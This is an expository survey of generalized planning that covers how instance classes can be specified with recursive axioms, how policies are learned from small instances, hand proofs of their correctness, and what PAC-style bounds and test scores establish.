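First-order logic can express many of the missing constraints, such as "no package is in two places", but not that no tower is a ring. Suppose one description has 2m blocks in a single tower, and another has m blocks in a tower and m in a ring. If m is large, every block in the ring has the same surroundings as a block in the middle of a tall tower, with one block directly above it, one directly below, and so on for many steps in both directions. Whether a given formula is true depends only on the surroundings of blocks up to some fixed distance, and on how many blocks have each kind of surroundings, counted up to some fixed number. For large enough m, the formula therefore has the same truth value in both descriptions, although only the single tower is legal.

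The same example confirms that no first-order formula can define "above" from "on" alone, since "no block is above itself" would then exclude rings.

Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, solve the problem with recursion, using *axioms*, which are PDDL rules that derive new atoms from those in the state. The first axiom puts block A above block B if A rests directly on B or on a third block already known to be above B. The second makes the state illegal if any block is above itself.

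A program starts with no "above" atoms and applies the first axiom until it adds nothing new. If A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, the program derives that C is above A in the first round, that B is above A in the second, and that A is above A in the third, so the state is illegal.

For a fixed domain, this check takes polynomial time in the size of the instance. Grundke and colleagues also let the axioms use an arbitrary ordering of the objects, provided the answer is the same for every ordering. The axioms can then express every property decidable in polynomial time. One of their examples is solvability in Transport, where trucks deliver packages by road. Solvability requires that, for every package not yet at its destination, some truck with capacity can reach both the package and the destination.

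Solvability is harder to specify in other domains. Deciding whether an instance of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is solvable is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Axioms of this kind can therefore define the solvable Sokoban instances only if every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Is learning unavoidable?

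Geffner and Bonet argue that learning is necessary because the specification is missing. Without one, deduction cannot produce a policy, so the policy has to come from instances. They add that first-order logic is not sufficient to write the specification. They accept that, as a result, a proof for the whole class is sometimes possible but never assured.

A specification is still possible despite the limits of first-order logic, because axioms with recursion can express what first-order logic can't. Grundke and colleagues note that Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2011) had already defined legal initial states in first-order logic with transitive closure.

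In practice, domains come without a specification of their instances. Haslum and Scholz proposed a language for constraints on instances in 2003, but Müller and colleagues report that the planning community never adopted it. *Exploring Instance Generation for Automated Planning* (2020) proposed adding a section to PDDL files for these constraints, with keywords such as exactly-k, which can require a robot to start in exactly one place. As of 2026, PDDL still had no standard way to specify the class of instances.

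Stein and colleagues take the opposite view to the tutorial. They treat the class of instances as part of the problem, so the user should specify which instances a general plan has to solve, just as the user of an ordinary planner supplies an initial state and a goal.

Stein and colleagues have the better argument for anyone who wants a proof. Learning still requires choosing a class, because somebody has to select the training instances, and that selection reflects a view of which instances matter. Someone must also decide how to treat unsolvable instances. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* requires a general plan to recognise when an instance has no solution, whereas under the definition that Stein and colleagues use, a single unsolvable instance in the class makes a correctness proof impossible.

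### Writing down the Spanner class

Spanner, where a man collects single-use spanners on a one-way path and tightens nuts at the gate, is a good test of both positions. Stein and colleagues specify its instances in the language of the proof assistant Lean, which allows recursive definitions. Their conditions include:

- no location can be reached from itself by following the links;
- there are at least as many spanners as nuts;
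- every nut is loose at the start, and the goal is to tighten them all.

These conditions are not enough. Suppose the path forks, with one spanner on each branch, and both branches lead to a gate with two loose nuts. This instance meets the conditions, because no location can be reached from itself and there are two spanners for two nuts. But the man can walk along only one branch, so he arrives with one spanner. A full specification must also exclude forks, spanners already used up, and spanners off the man's route.

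If a specification is too weak in this way, no proof exists and any attempt to find one will fail, though an attempt can also fail because the proof is difficult. A specification that is too strong is harder to notice. If it allowed only one nut, a proof could succeed while covering far fewer instances than intended. If two of its conditions contradicted each other, the class would be empty and any program would be provably correct on it. One safeguard is to check that the specification accepts benchmark instances. This will not reveal a restriction that the benchmarks share, which is a real risk because Stein and colleagues based their constraints partly on existing generators and example problems.

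Francès and colleagues' program learned a policy for Spanner from three small instances without a specification, as the tutorial recommends. The policy solved all 30 instances from a 2011 planning competition, and the researchers proved by hand that it is correct on the whole class. But the proof still relied on knowledge of what Spanner instances look like.

### An action that does nothing

The learned policy also depends on the action model. It uses three features: n is the number of loose nuts, h is the number of objects the man is not holding, and e is true when there is no spanner or nut at his location. There are two rules, and the second offers a choice of effects:

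- walk on: {n > 0, h > 0, e} ↦ {e?}
- work here: {n > 0, h > 0, ¬e} ↦ {h↓, e?} or {n↓}

At an empty location the man can only walk, and "walk on" allows this because walking leaves n and h unchanged. At a location with a spanner, "work here" requires h or n to fall. Walking lowers neither, so the man must pick up the spanner before he leaves and never leaves behind one he needs.

If we add an action "wait" that changes nothing, every plan that worked before still works, and no new state becomes reachable. But waiting at an empty location also leaves n and h unchanged, and the effect e? permits e to stay the same, so the policy now allows the man to wait forever. It is no longer acyclic, so by Bonet and Geffner's theorem it no longer solves the class. Francès and colleagues note that the effect {e?} could not appear in this rule if the domain had such actions.

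The Sieve, the test for structural termination, would have rejected this policy even without "wait", because "walk on" can repeat without lowering any number. The policy terminates only because the man has no option but to walk on from an empty location and the path never leads back. If the map contained a ring of empty locations, he could walk round it forever.

The policy becomes robust if we let d be the number of links left to the gate and give "walk on" the effects {d↓, e?}. Waiting doesn't lower d, so the rule excludes it. Every step now lowers d, h or n, and no rule raises any of them, so the policy terminates whatever other actions the domain contains. But a learner that selects the simplest features doesn't need d if its training instances have no "wait" action. The two-rule policy for clearing a block doesn't need this repair, because both of its rules require a change in H, which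 records whether the gripper is full.

### Actions that can fail

*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extends general policies to domains where actions can have more than one possible outcome, as many real actions do. It assumes fairness, which means that an agent that keeps repeating an action in the same state eventually sees each of its outcomes.

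Hofmann and Geffner's method first replaces each action with several deterministic ones, one for each outcome, as if the agent could choose the outcome. Rules that solve these easier problems may be too optimistic, so the policy also has *constraints* that describe dead ends. It allows an action if at least one outcome fits a rule and no outcome fits a constraint. They prove that such a policy solves the original class if the rules solve the deterministic version while respecting the constraints, and the constraints cover every reachable dead end.

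In their Doors domain, a player moves through a row of rooms and cannot go back. Each move may open or close the doors of the room the player enters. If the last door is closed, the player needs a key from the first room. An agent that could choose outcomes would never need the key, because it could always choose an open door. When outcomes are left to chance, a player who leaves the first room without the key may get stuck. The learned constraint therefore excludes states in which the player has left the first room without the key, unless the player is already at the goal or stands before the last door while it is open.

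To prove a policy correct in this setting, one shows that it never enters a dead end, always offers an action, and lowers some measure of the remaining distance in at least one outcome of every action it allows. In the deterministic case every step has to make progress, but here a bad outcome may undo some. For instance, an acrobat who walks along a beam may fall off and have to return to the ladder. Jumping is faster but can break the acrobat's leg, which is a dead end. The learned constraint therefore forbids jumping. Hofmann and Geffner proved the learned policies correct by hand for this domain and two others, Doors and Islands. Their method found policies that solved all the test problems in 7 of 12 domains, or 9 when the constraints described bad transitions instead of bad states.

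The guarantee is weaker than before because it covers only fair runs and does not limit their length. It also depends on which actions can fail. Suppose the man in Spanner sometimes drops a spanner as he picks it up, and it lands where it was. He can try again, and under fairness the learned policy still succeeds. If instead a spanner can wear out without tightening its nut, no policy can guarantee success on any instance with a loose nut, because all the spanners might wear out, however many there are. One could still ask how likely the man is to succeed.

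Hofmann and Geffner point out that a policy that is correct from every solvable state also copes with random disturbances that create no new dead ends. After a disturbance, a program that returns a complete list of actions has to run again from the new state, which its theorem may not cover. In Spanner, the condition that every nut starts loose is false once the man has tightened one. Satellite has a similar failure when an instrument is already on, which is unusual at the start but normal halfway through a run.

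### Models learned from data

If nobody has written the action schemas, a program has to learn how actions change the state. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network predicts the next state, and the system generates a plan by chaining these predictions. In several domains, this approach succeeded more often on problems unlike the training data than networks that predict actions directly, although it used far fewer training instances. These test results do not establish that the network predicts every transition correctly, which a proof would have to assume.

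Small errors matter more as instances grow. Suppose a model predicts 99.9 per cent of transitions correctly and its errors are independent. Clearing the bottom block of a fifty-block tower takes 97 steps, and the model predicts all of them correctly about 91 per cent of the time. For a 1,000-step plan, this falls to about 37 per cent. An infinite class usually has no maximum plan length, so no fixed error rate above zero is low enough for all its instances.

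If a program instead learns explicit action schemas, a person can read and correct them, and the schemas can serve as premises in a proof. What is proved applies to the real domain only if the schemas are true there.

### Checking the premises

Every guarantee for a general plan thus assumes that the instance belongs to the class and that the action schemas are true. Because these premises are explicit, one can check them separately. With axioms like those of Grundke and colleagues, one can test each new instance in polynomial time before acting and reject any that the theorem does not cover. The action model can't be confirmed in advance, but a system that observes the full state can compare the result of each action with what its schema predicts. A mismatch identifies the faulty schema and shows that the guarantee no longer applies to the run. With a machine-checked proof, one can also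 find out whether the proof needs a premise by deleting the premise and rechecking the proof. By contrast, the Satellite program's score on the ordinary generator did not reveal that its success depended on instruments being off at the start.

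## Learning policies as rules from a few small instances

For most domains, nobody has written by hand a general policy or an abstraction that could be proved correct. Symbolic learners find one by examining a few small instances, and return a short, readable set of rules over features. These methods come with theorems, but most of these cover only the training instances, so one has to check for each method how much of the guarantee extends to the rest of the class.

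### Learning the abstraction

In *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, Bonet, Francès and Geffner keep the model-based approach but use a program to find the model. The program records transitions from a few hand-picked instances. If it records one move from a state, it records all of them, and the state is called *expanded*. The program looks for features and abstract actions that are *sound on the sample*, meaning that whenever an abstract action is applicable in an expanded state, some recorded move from that state changes the features as the action describes. Ordinary soundness requires the same of every reachable state of every instance.

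A SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a logical formula, carries out the search. The main constraint compares pairs of states. If the same chosen Boolean features are true in states s and t, and the same chosen numerical features are zero, then the same abstract actions are applicable in both. Any move from s that one of these actions represents must therefore have a counterpart from t that changes the features in the same way. The experiments required counterparts only for the moves on an example plan. For Q_clear, the class whose goal is to clear a target block, this reduced the formula from 59.6 million clauses to 767,000. The features must also distinguish goal states from all others. Once the solver has found the features and actions, a planner solves the resulting QNP.

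One instance with five blocks provided 927 transitions for Q_clear. From 322 candidate features, the solver selected H (the gripper holds a block), n (the number of blocks above the target) and X (the gripper holds the target). But the researchers wrote the initial and goal conditions by hand and kept the goal condition n = 0, which is unsound. They could have used X to write a sound one, {¬X, n = 0}.

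The method's theorem states that if the abstract actions that are sound on the sample are also sound on the whole class, the policy solves every instance that fits the initial and goal conditions. The planner's part of the argument is deductive and covers towers of any height. The sample only makes the soundness premise plausible, so it still needs a proof. Cui and colleagues later used a theorem prover to prove soundness for three of the four abstractions, in their own versions of the domains.

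### A grammar for features

The candidate features come from a *description logic*, a formal language for describing sets of objects. A *concept* denotes a set of objects in a given state, and a *role* denotes a set of pairs. The domain's one-place predicates are the basic concepts and its two-place predicates are the basic roles. Each predicate that matters to the goal also has a goal version, marked g, which describes how things should be. The grammar combines these into larger expressions:

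| Expression | What it denotes |
|---|---|
| on⁺ | pairs in which one block is somewhere above the other |
| ∃on⁺.{x} | the blocks above x |
| at_g = at | the objects whose location matches the goal |
| ¬(at_g = at) | the objects whose location does not match the goal |
| ∀on⁺.(on_g = on) | the objects with everything beneath them in its goal position |

Counting the members of a concept gives a numerical feature, such as n, which counts the members of ∃on⁺.{x}. The grammar also produces distances, such as the fewest steps along unblocked cells from an agent to a reward. The complexity of a feature is the size of its syntax tree. n has complexity 4 because its expression consists of "on", the closure sign, the set {x} and the quantifier. The pool contains every feature up to some complexity limit, usually 8.

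The training states affect the pool in two ways. If two concepts denote the same objects in every training state, the program keeps only the one it generated first. It also turns any count that never exceeds one in training into a Boolean. In the 2021 system of Francès and colleagues, this Boolean is true when the count is exactly one. If every training robot had a single gripper, "number of balls carried" would become such a Boolean, and it would be false for a robot holding two balls.

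### The Max-SAT learner

Francès and colleagues drop the abstract model and learn the policy directly. Their program, D2L, computes the full state space of each training instance. It then sets up a formula with three kinds of variables. Select(f) means that the policy uses feature f. Good(s, s′) means that the policy allows the move from s to s′. V(s, d) gives state s the numerical label d. The constraints are:

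- every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end has a good move;
- no good move leads to a dead end;
- each state has one label, between the length of its shortest plan and twice that length, and every good move leads to a lower label;
- some selected feature distinguishes each goal state from each non-goal state;
- some selected feature separates each good move from each move that is not good.

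The first three constraints make the policy closed, safe and acyclic on the training instances. The last one, the *separation constraint*, ensures that rules over the selected features can pick out the good moves. If the features did not distinguish a good move from a bad one, any rule that allowed one would also allow the other.

As printed, the separation constraint compares only how the features change, but the policy learned for Gripper shows that it must also compare the conditions. That policy picks up a ball when the robot holds none and leaves the room when it holds one. Picking up a second ball would change the features in the same way as picking up the first, so only the condition that the robot holds no ball separates the two moves.

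The program builds the policy by turning each good move into a rule C ↦ E, where C records the truth values and zero tests before the move and E records the changes. Many selections of features usually satisfy the constraints. A *weighted Max-SAT* solver finds one that satisfies all hard constraints while minimising a total weight, which here is the total complexity of the selected features.

For Q_clear, a single five-block instance has 1,161 transitions and gives a pool of 532 features. The solver selected three: H, n and c, which is true when the target is clear. Their complexities are 1, 4 and 3, for a total cost of 8. The other classes needed similarly few features:

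| Class | Training instances | Transitions | Features in pool | Selected | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a block | 1 | 1,161 | 532 | 3 | 3 | 6 s |
| Put x on y | 1 | 1,852 | 1,412 | 5 | 7 | 33 s |
| Gripper | 1 | 1,140 | 835 | 3 | 4 | 2 s |
| Collect rewards | 1 | 432 | 514 | 2 | 2 | 2 s |
| Deliver packages | 2 | 42,473 | 1,373 | 4 | 6 | 3,071 s |
| Visit all cells | 1 | 2,396 | 188 | 2 | 1 | 3 s |
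| Spanner | 3 | 10,777 | 764 | 3 | 2 | 32 s |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 2 | 4,706 | 1,073 | 4 | 5 | 41 s |
| Blocksworld, full goals | 2 | 4,275 | 1,896 | 3 | 1 | 80 s |

Francès and colleagues prove that the formula has a solution exactly when some policy over the pool distinguishes goals from non-goals and solves the training instances and their *variants*. A variant is a training instance that starts from another reachable state, as long as that state is not a dead end. The policy read off from a solution solves all of these. (The "exactly when" needs the limit on the labels to be loose enough. With the factor of two used in the experiments, the program misses any policy that takes more than twice the shortest plan.)

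The theorem does not cover any other instance. The preference for simple features is a reason to expect the policy to generalise, but it plays no part in the proof. A larger instance may also contain a combination of truth values and zero tests that never occurred in training, and then no rule applies.

### Two policies that fit the same sample

A small version of Gripper shows how this can go wrong. The features are again A (the robot is in room A), n (balls in room A) and m (balls the robot holds). All the balls start in room A and have to go to room B. Two policies share the rules for room B:

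- drop: {¬A, m > 0} ↦ {m↓}
- return: {¬A, n > 0, m = 0} ↦ {A}

They differ in room A. The *full-load* policy picks up every ball before it leaves:

- {A, n > 0} ↦ {n↓, m↑}
- {A, n = 0, m > 0} ↦ {¬A}

The *single-ball* policy leaves as soon as it holds something:

- {A, n > 0, m = 0} ↦ {n↓, m↑}
- {A, m > 0} ↦ {¬A}

Suppose the only training instance has two balls and a robot with two grippers. Both policies solve it from every reachable state. The full-load policy takes five steps from the start and the single-ball policy takes seven, which is within the factor of two. Both policies use the same three features, so they have the same cost, and a learner that minimises it could return either.

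With three balls, the full-load policy picks up two and stops. One ball is still in room A, so the rule for leaving does not apply, and no gripper is free to pick up that ball and lower n. The single-ball policy moves any number of balls, because each round trip lowers n by one.

The same instance would also be misleading training data for the program that learns abstractions. An abstract action for picking up a ball is sound on this sample even without a precondition that a gripper is free, because the robot's grippers are never all full while a ball is left in room A.

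Adding a third ball to the training instance would eliminate the full-load policy. Francès and colleagues trained on four balls, and they advise choosing instances large enough to avoid overfitting but small enough to expand completely. But the full-load policy is correct, and produces shorter plans, on the class of instances with at least as many grippers as balls. The two-ball instance belongs to that class too, so the sample alone does not determine which policy is wanted.

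For a fixed pool of features, some finite training set is always sufficient to rule out every incorrect policy. The pool allows only finitely many policies, and each incorrect one fails on at least one instance of the class. If the training set includes one such instance for each incorrect policy, any policy that solves the whole set is correct on the class. The same reasoning supports a remark by Bonet, Francès and Geffner that soundness on the sample and true soundness converge when the sample is large enough. But the argument gives no way to recognise a sufficient set without already knowing which policies are incorrect.

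### Proofs by hand

Francès and colleagues argue separately for each of the nine learned policies that it solves the whole class. They show that the policy is closed and that it is *descending*, which means every step it allows lowers some measure of the state. Such a policy is acyclic, so it solves the class if the domain has no dead ends. The measure is usually a short list of numbers compared in order, so a later number matters only when all earlier ones are tied. The arguments assume that the class determines which states are valid.

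The most ambitious proof concerns Blocksworld with goals that specify a place for every block. This is a broader Blocksworld class than the automatic soundness proofs have covered. A single action moves a block directly from one place to another, and the table counts as an object that is always clear. The policy uses c for the number of clear objects, t for the number of objects that are not on their target, and w for the number of objects with everything beneath them in its goal position. All three are positive before the goal, so the policy needs only one rule, with four permitted effects:

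{c↑}, {c↑, t?, w↑}, {c↑, t↓} or {c↓, t↓}.

The number of clear objects, c, rises exactly when a block moves from another block to the table, and falls exactly when a block moves from the table onto another block. A move that lowers both c and t therefore takes a block from the table to its target. This effect omits w, so w must stay the same, which is possible only if everything beneath the target is already in place. The other effects move blocks to the table, but none of them allows the policy to take apart a finished piece of a tower, because that would raise t without raising w.

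The measure's first entry is the number of blocks not yet correctly placed, and its second is the number of blocks not on the table. Building on a finished base lowers the first entry. Moving a misplaced block to the table lowers the second and never raises the first. The policy is also closed, because if some misplaced block is off the table, a clear one can be moved to the table, and if all misplaced blocks are on the table, the target of at least one of them is ready.

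The proof for Spanner is less complete, and Francès and colleagues describe it as an intuition. Their measure lists the number of spanners left behind, the number of loose nuts and the distance to the gate. Picking up a spanner changes none of these, so, contrary to their claim, the measure does not fall at every step. Adding a last entry, the number of objects the man is not holding, fixes this.

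For Miconic, the researchers first had to correct the domain file, because in the standard version a passenger who has already reached their destination can reappear on their original floor. The proof applies to the corrected version.

### Does the learner inherit the guarantee?

After describing the guarantee of model-based methods, Francès and colleagues add that their own method does without a model but "inherits these formal properties".

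It is hard to justify concluding that a policy learned from a few small instances solves the whole class. In the model-based route, soundness is a premise about single steps, from which the planner deduces that every run on every instance reaches the goal. The Max-SAT learner has no such premise. It rules out cycles using labels that exist only for training states, so its constraints do not show that the policy is acyclic on larger instances. Concluding that the policy solves the class would require assuming that it stays closed, safe and acyclic outside the sample, which is what needs to be shown.

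The same paper leaves the synthesis of provably correct policies to future work. Bonet and Geffner, two of its three authors, wrote in 2025 that for this method "correct generalization is not guaranteed", though one can establish it by analysing the policy. Like the earlier approach, the learner produces readable rules, which made the hand proofs possible.

### Termination by construction

The Max-SAT learner has to expand every state of its training instances, which limits it to small ones. In their 2025 paper, Bonet and Geffner avoid this by letting a planner solve the training instances and treating the steps of its plans as good moves. The program then only has to choose features. This is a *hitting set* problem: given a list of sets, find a cheap selection that includes at least one element of each set. The list contains

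- for each good move, the set of features that change during it;
- for each pair of a good and a bad move, the set of features that change differently;
- for each pair of a goal state and a non-goal state, the set of features whose truth value or zero test differs.

The program adds features greedily, weighing the number of sets each one hits against its complexity. Each feature it adds must be monotone, or become monotone given others in the selection, as the stratification test for structural termination requires. Every policy it returns therefore terminates on every instance.

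The other two properties depend on trial runs. If the policy gets stuck on a training instance, the program adds the planner's next step to the good moves. If the policy enters a dead end, the program marks the last step as bad. It then selects features again and repeats the test. A state counts as a dead end if the planner finds no plan from it, so an incomplete planner could mislabel a solvable state. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves a *finite* class if the good moves include one from every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end, and the bad moves include every step from such a state into a dead end. They consider such complete lists impractical even for finite classes, and the program works with much shorter ones.

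The method handles far larger inputs. For Q_clear, it needed one plan with seven good moves, selected two features from a pool of 13,579 and finished in about ten seconds. For Blocksworld with a gripper and arbitrary goals, it used a pool of 100,897 features and five ten-block instances, which have millions of reachable states. It returned 24 rules over seven features after about three and a half hours.

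Geffner and Bonet list 21 successes and 14 failures in their 2026 tutorial. A success means that the policy solves every instance in a finite training collection of 5 to 460 instances. The 21 successes come from 14 domains, because several entries are versions of the same domain. Many versions are restricted to one package, one truck or one aeroplane. Unrestricted Logistics is among the failures.

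Three failures were timeouts after twelve hours: Freecell, Satellite and a Blocksworld version without a gripper. (The 2025 paper reports that the new method solves every domain that the earlier symbolic learners solved. The tutorial lists this version of Blocksworld as a success for the Max-SAT learner, so the two experiments may have used different encodings or instances.)

In the other 11 cases, including Rovers, Depot, Driverlog and Logistics, an example plan contained a good move that changed no feature in the pool, so the move could not count as progress under any rule. Bonet and Geffner believe that higher complexity limits would not help in most of these domains, because the grammar cannot express the necessary features. The grammar's features are essentially those definable in first-order logic with two variables and counting.

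Bonet and Geffner also tested the policies from 14 of the successful entries on larger instances, and 13 of them reached the goal on every instance. But when a policy had no permitted next step, they allowed a short search for a later state that fitted one of its rules. For Blocksworld with arbitrary goals, the policy was closed on its ten-block training instances but not on some of the instances with 20 to 45 blocks, which needed this search. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, coverage fell to 41.7 per cent even with the search. For one-stone Sokoban on a 7 × 7 grid, the program produced 50 rules over 15 features to solve eight instances, a result Bonet and Geffner describe as highly overfitted.

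A policy with built-in termination cannot loop, so on a new instance it either reaches the goal or stops elsewhere, and an observer can tell which. If it stops in a dead end, however, the goal is already unreachable by the time the observer notices the failure.

### Rules from goal regression

Chen, Hofmann, Klassen and McIlraith present the system Moose in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*. Its rules contain ordinary action sequences instead of feature changes. For each training problem, Moose takes the goal atoms one at a time, finds a shortest plan for each and executes it before moving on to the next. By default, it repeats this for up to three orders of the atoms.

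It then generalises each plan by *goal regression*, which works backwards from a goal to the facts that have to hold before an action. For a set of atoms g and an action a with preconditions pre(a), the result is

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a),

where add(a) contains the atoms that a makes true. The operation is defined only if a adds at least one atom of g and deletes none.

In their example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to fetch a cake from the backyard. The plan has four steps, and regression from its end gives one condition for each of its endings:

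| Actions still to perform | What has to hold first |
|---|---|
| put down | robot in the kitchen, holding the cake |
| move, put down | robot in the backyard, holding the cake |
| pick up, move, put down | robot and cake in the backyard, hand free |
| move, pick up, move, put down | robot in the kitchen, cake in the backyard, hand free |

The dog never appears, because its position makes no difference. Moose replaces each object with a variable and stores every row as a rule. To solve a new problem, it repeatedly applies a matching rule with the fewest steps left to an unachieved goal atom. It reports failure if no rule matches or the run enters a cycle.

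When Moose replaces objects with variables, coincidences in the example carry over into the rules. Here the robot starts in the kitchen and the cake has to go to the kitchen, so the four-step rule covers only cases where the robot starts at the cake's destination. If the robot is in the garage instead, none of the four rules applies. To cover that case, Moose needs another training plan in which the robot doesn't start at the destination.

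Chen and his co-authors prove that Moose learns a correct general plan for any class of problems that meets certain conditions. Geffner and Bonet describe these as problems in which the goal atoms can be achieved one at a time, in any order, without undoing progress on the others, and with a fixed limit on the number of steps any single atom requires. The guarantee applies to the learning method, so once a class is shown to meet the conditions, the learned plans don't each need their own proof of correctness.

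A finite set of rules is enough because the number of steps is limited. A plan of bounded length involves a bounded number of objects, so there are only finitely many different plans once variables replace the objects. A finite training set can include them all, though the garage example shows that a poorly chosen one may miss some. The delivery domain satisfies the step limit because the robot can move between any two locations in one step.

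Q_clear falls outside the class. If two blocks are above the target, regression produces a rule that applies when a clear block is on a block that is on the target. A tower with 49 blocks above the target needs a rule with a chain of 49 blocks, so no finite set of such rules covers every height. The two-rule policy over H and n does cover every height, because n stands for a chain of any length. Spanner also violates the independence condition. In a shortest plan for tightening one nut, the agent picks up one spanner and walks past the rest, and the remaining nuts can then never be tightened.

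## What test scores and statistical bounds establish

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that needs no proof about the domain. If a learned policy agrees with enough random examples, its chance of solving a new random instance from the same source is probably at least 1 − ε. This guarantee is only statistical, but the theory gives a formula for the number of examples required.

### Learning to act from a teacher

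The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. "Approximately" means that the learned rule may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. "Probably" means that the rule may exceed this error rate, with probability at most δ, because the sample was unrepresentative.

Khardon (1999), in *Learning to Take Actions*, extended PAC learning to strategies that choose actions. A fixed distribution D supplies a random starting state and goal, and the strategy has a limited number of steps to reach the goal. The quality of a strategy is the probability that such a run succeeds. The learner doesn't know what the actions do and only observes the runs of a teacher. Khardon assumes that

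- the runs are independent, and later problems come from the same D;
- the strategies are deterministic, although the world may be random;
- the teacher's strategy belongs to a finite class H, and the learner always finds a member of H that matches the teacher's action at every step of every observed run.

The theorem states that if the number of runs m is at least (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned strategy's quality is at most ε below the teacher's.

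This holds because a strategy in H that departs from the teacher on more than a fraction ε of the teacher's runs matches it on m random runs with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such strategies, so the probability that any of them matches the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm), which is at most δ for the stated m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned strategy therefore matches the teacher on at least 1 − ε of all runs, and on those it succeeds whenever the teacher does. The examples must be whole runs because a single different action can lead to states that the teacher never visits.

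The guarantee is relative to the teacher's performance. A learner with ε = 0.05 whose teacher solves 60 per cent of problems can expect to solve at least 55 per cent. Khardon presents this as a deliberate weakening of the requirement that a plan solve every instance, because earlier work had proved negative results about such plans.

The number of runs the formula requires depends heavily on the size of H. Khardon's strategies are ordered lists of rules, in which the first rule that applies determines the action. With two predicates in each condition, two arguments per predicate, and at most eight objects, predicates and actions, his counting formula gives about 1.1 billion possible rules. If every ordering of them counts as a strategy, about 430 billion runs are needed for ε = δ = 0.05. Limiting the list to 20 rules reduces this to about 8,400.

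In *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains*, Khardon (1997) had already tested such a learner on Blocksworld and a logistics domain. Strictly, the theorem did not cover the Blocksworld experiments, because the teacher was a planner whose choices followed no strategy in H, so no list of rules matched all the examples.

### One instance instead of 690

The same argument applies to the Max-SAT learner, which found a policy for Q_clear (the class whose goal is to clear a target block) from one five-block instance. The argument doesn't need a teacher here, because a policy that fails on more than a fraction ε of instances solves all m random ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

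The learned policy has three features from a pool of 532, and three rules. One can choose three features in 24,953,460 ways. With three features there are 2³ = 8 combinations of truth values and zero tests for the condition, and 3³ = 27 combinations of "rises", "falls" and "stays the same" for the effect. This gives 216 possible rules, and 1,656,360 ways to choose three of them. So

ln|H| = ln 24,953,460 + ln 1,656,360 ≈ 17.0 + 14.3 ≈ 31.4,

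and with ε = δ = 0.05,

m ≥ (31.4 + 3.0)/0.05 ≈ 690.

Even this count makes m a little too low. One of the learner's three rules leaves open whether the target becomes clear, so it counts as two of the 216, and using four rules instead of three raises m to about 770. The theorem also requires choosing H before seeing the data, and nobody knew in advance that three rules would be enough. Allowing any set of rules over three features raises m to about 3,400.

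Francès and colleagues used one instance, and their policy is correct on the whole class. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since 690 instances are sufficient and fewer may be enough. But the theorem can't explain why one was enough, so there must be another reason.

Part of the explanation is that one instance provides far more than one example. Five blocks and a gripper have 866 reachable states. The target is not clear in 521 of these, and the learner's constraints force the policy to succeed from each one. Every five-block instance of Q_clear has this same state space, apart from the names of the blocks, so the policy is guaranteed to be correct for all of them, with no ε or δ. However, the 521 starting points are not independent draws from the whole class, because none of them contains a sixth block. They are also repetitive, since the pool's features can separate the 1,161 transitions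 into only 55 groups.

The learner's preference for simple features also helps. A policy that works for five blocks by coincidence will often need an extra or more complex feature, and the solver then rejects it in favour of a simpler policy. There are exceptions, such as Gripper, where the full-load policy has the same total feature complexity as the single-ball policy but generalises less well. Preferring simple features favours the right policy when the class has a simple solution in the chosen feature language, which is an assumption about the domain. The separate proof by hand established correctness for towers of every height.

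### What a clean test record bounds

Testing a finished policy requires fewer instances than learning one, because there is only one hypothesis and the term ln|H| disappears. Suppose a policy solves all 120 instances in a random test set. If its true failure rate were 2.5 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.048. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent. The confidence level describes the test procedure, in that a policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such test series.

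Running m tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 3/m. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 such tests, and one in a million requires about three million. More tests lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test instances to choose the policy. If researchers try 1,000 policies on the same 120 instances and report one that solves them all, the bound must include the ln|H| term again and rises to about 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the instances were drawn at random, but benchmark sets are usually fixed collections. The learned Spanner policy solved 30 competition instances, and even if these had been random draws, the result would only bound its failure rate at about 10 per cent.

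### Small training instances, large tests

Both calculations require future instances to come from the same distribution as the sample. Generalised planning usually violates this condition on purpose. For example, *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues) defines the learning task with held-out test problems that often contain many more objects than the training problems. It calls a policy "satisficing" if the policy solves every test problem, which is a weaker property than correctness on the whole class.

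Performance can change greatly with size. Khardon's strategies, which he trained on eight blocks, solved about 80 per cent of new eight-block problems and 60 per cent of problems with twenty. Martín and Geffner (2004), in *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*, quote 48 per cent for twenty blocks from the 1997 report. They trained their own Blocksworld policy on the solutions of 50 random five-block problems. Whenever a policy failed some tests, they added the states it had handled wrongly, starting with the smallest failed problems, and learned again. Four of the resulting policies solved these percentages of fresh random problems:

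| Blocks per problem | Policy from 1,086 examples | Policy from 1,103 examples | Policy from 1,282 examples | Policy from 1,288 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.7 | 81.3 | 91.5 | 100 |
| 15 | 99.6 | 67.0 | 81.2 | 100 |
| 25 | 99.0 | 38.4 | 69.4 | 100 |

The policies learned from 1,086 and 1,282 examples perform almost equally well on five-block problems, but with 25 blocks one solves 99 per cent of the problems and the other 69 per cent. A test on five-block problems could not have shown which policy would do better on the larger ones.

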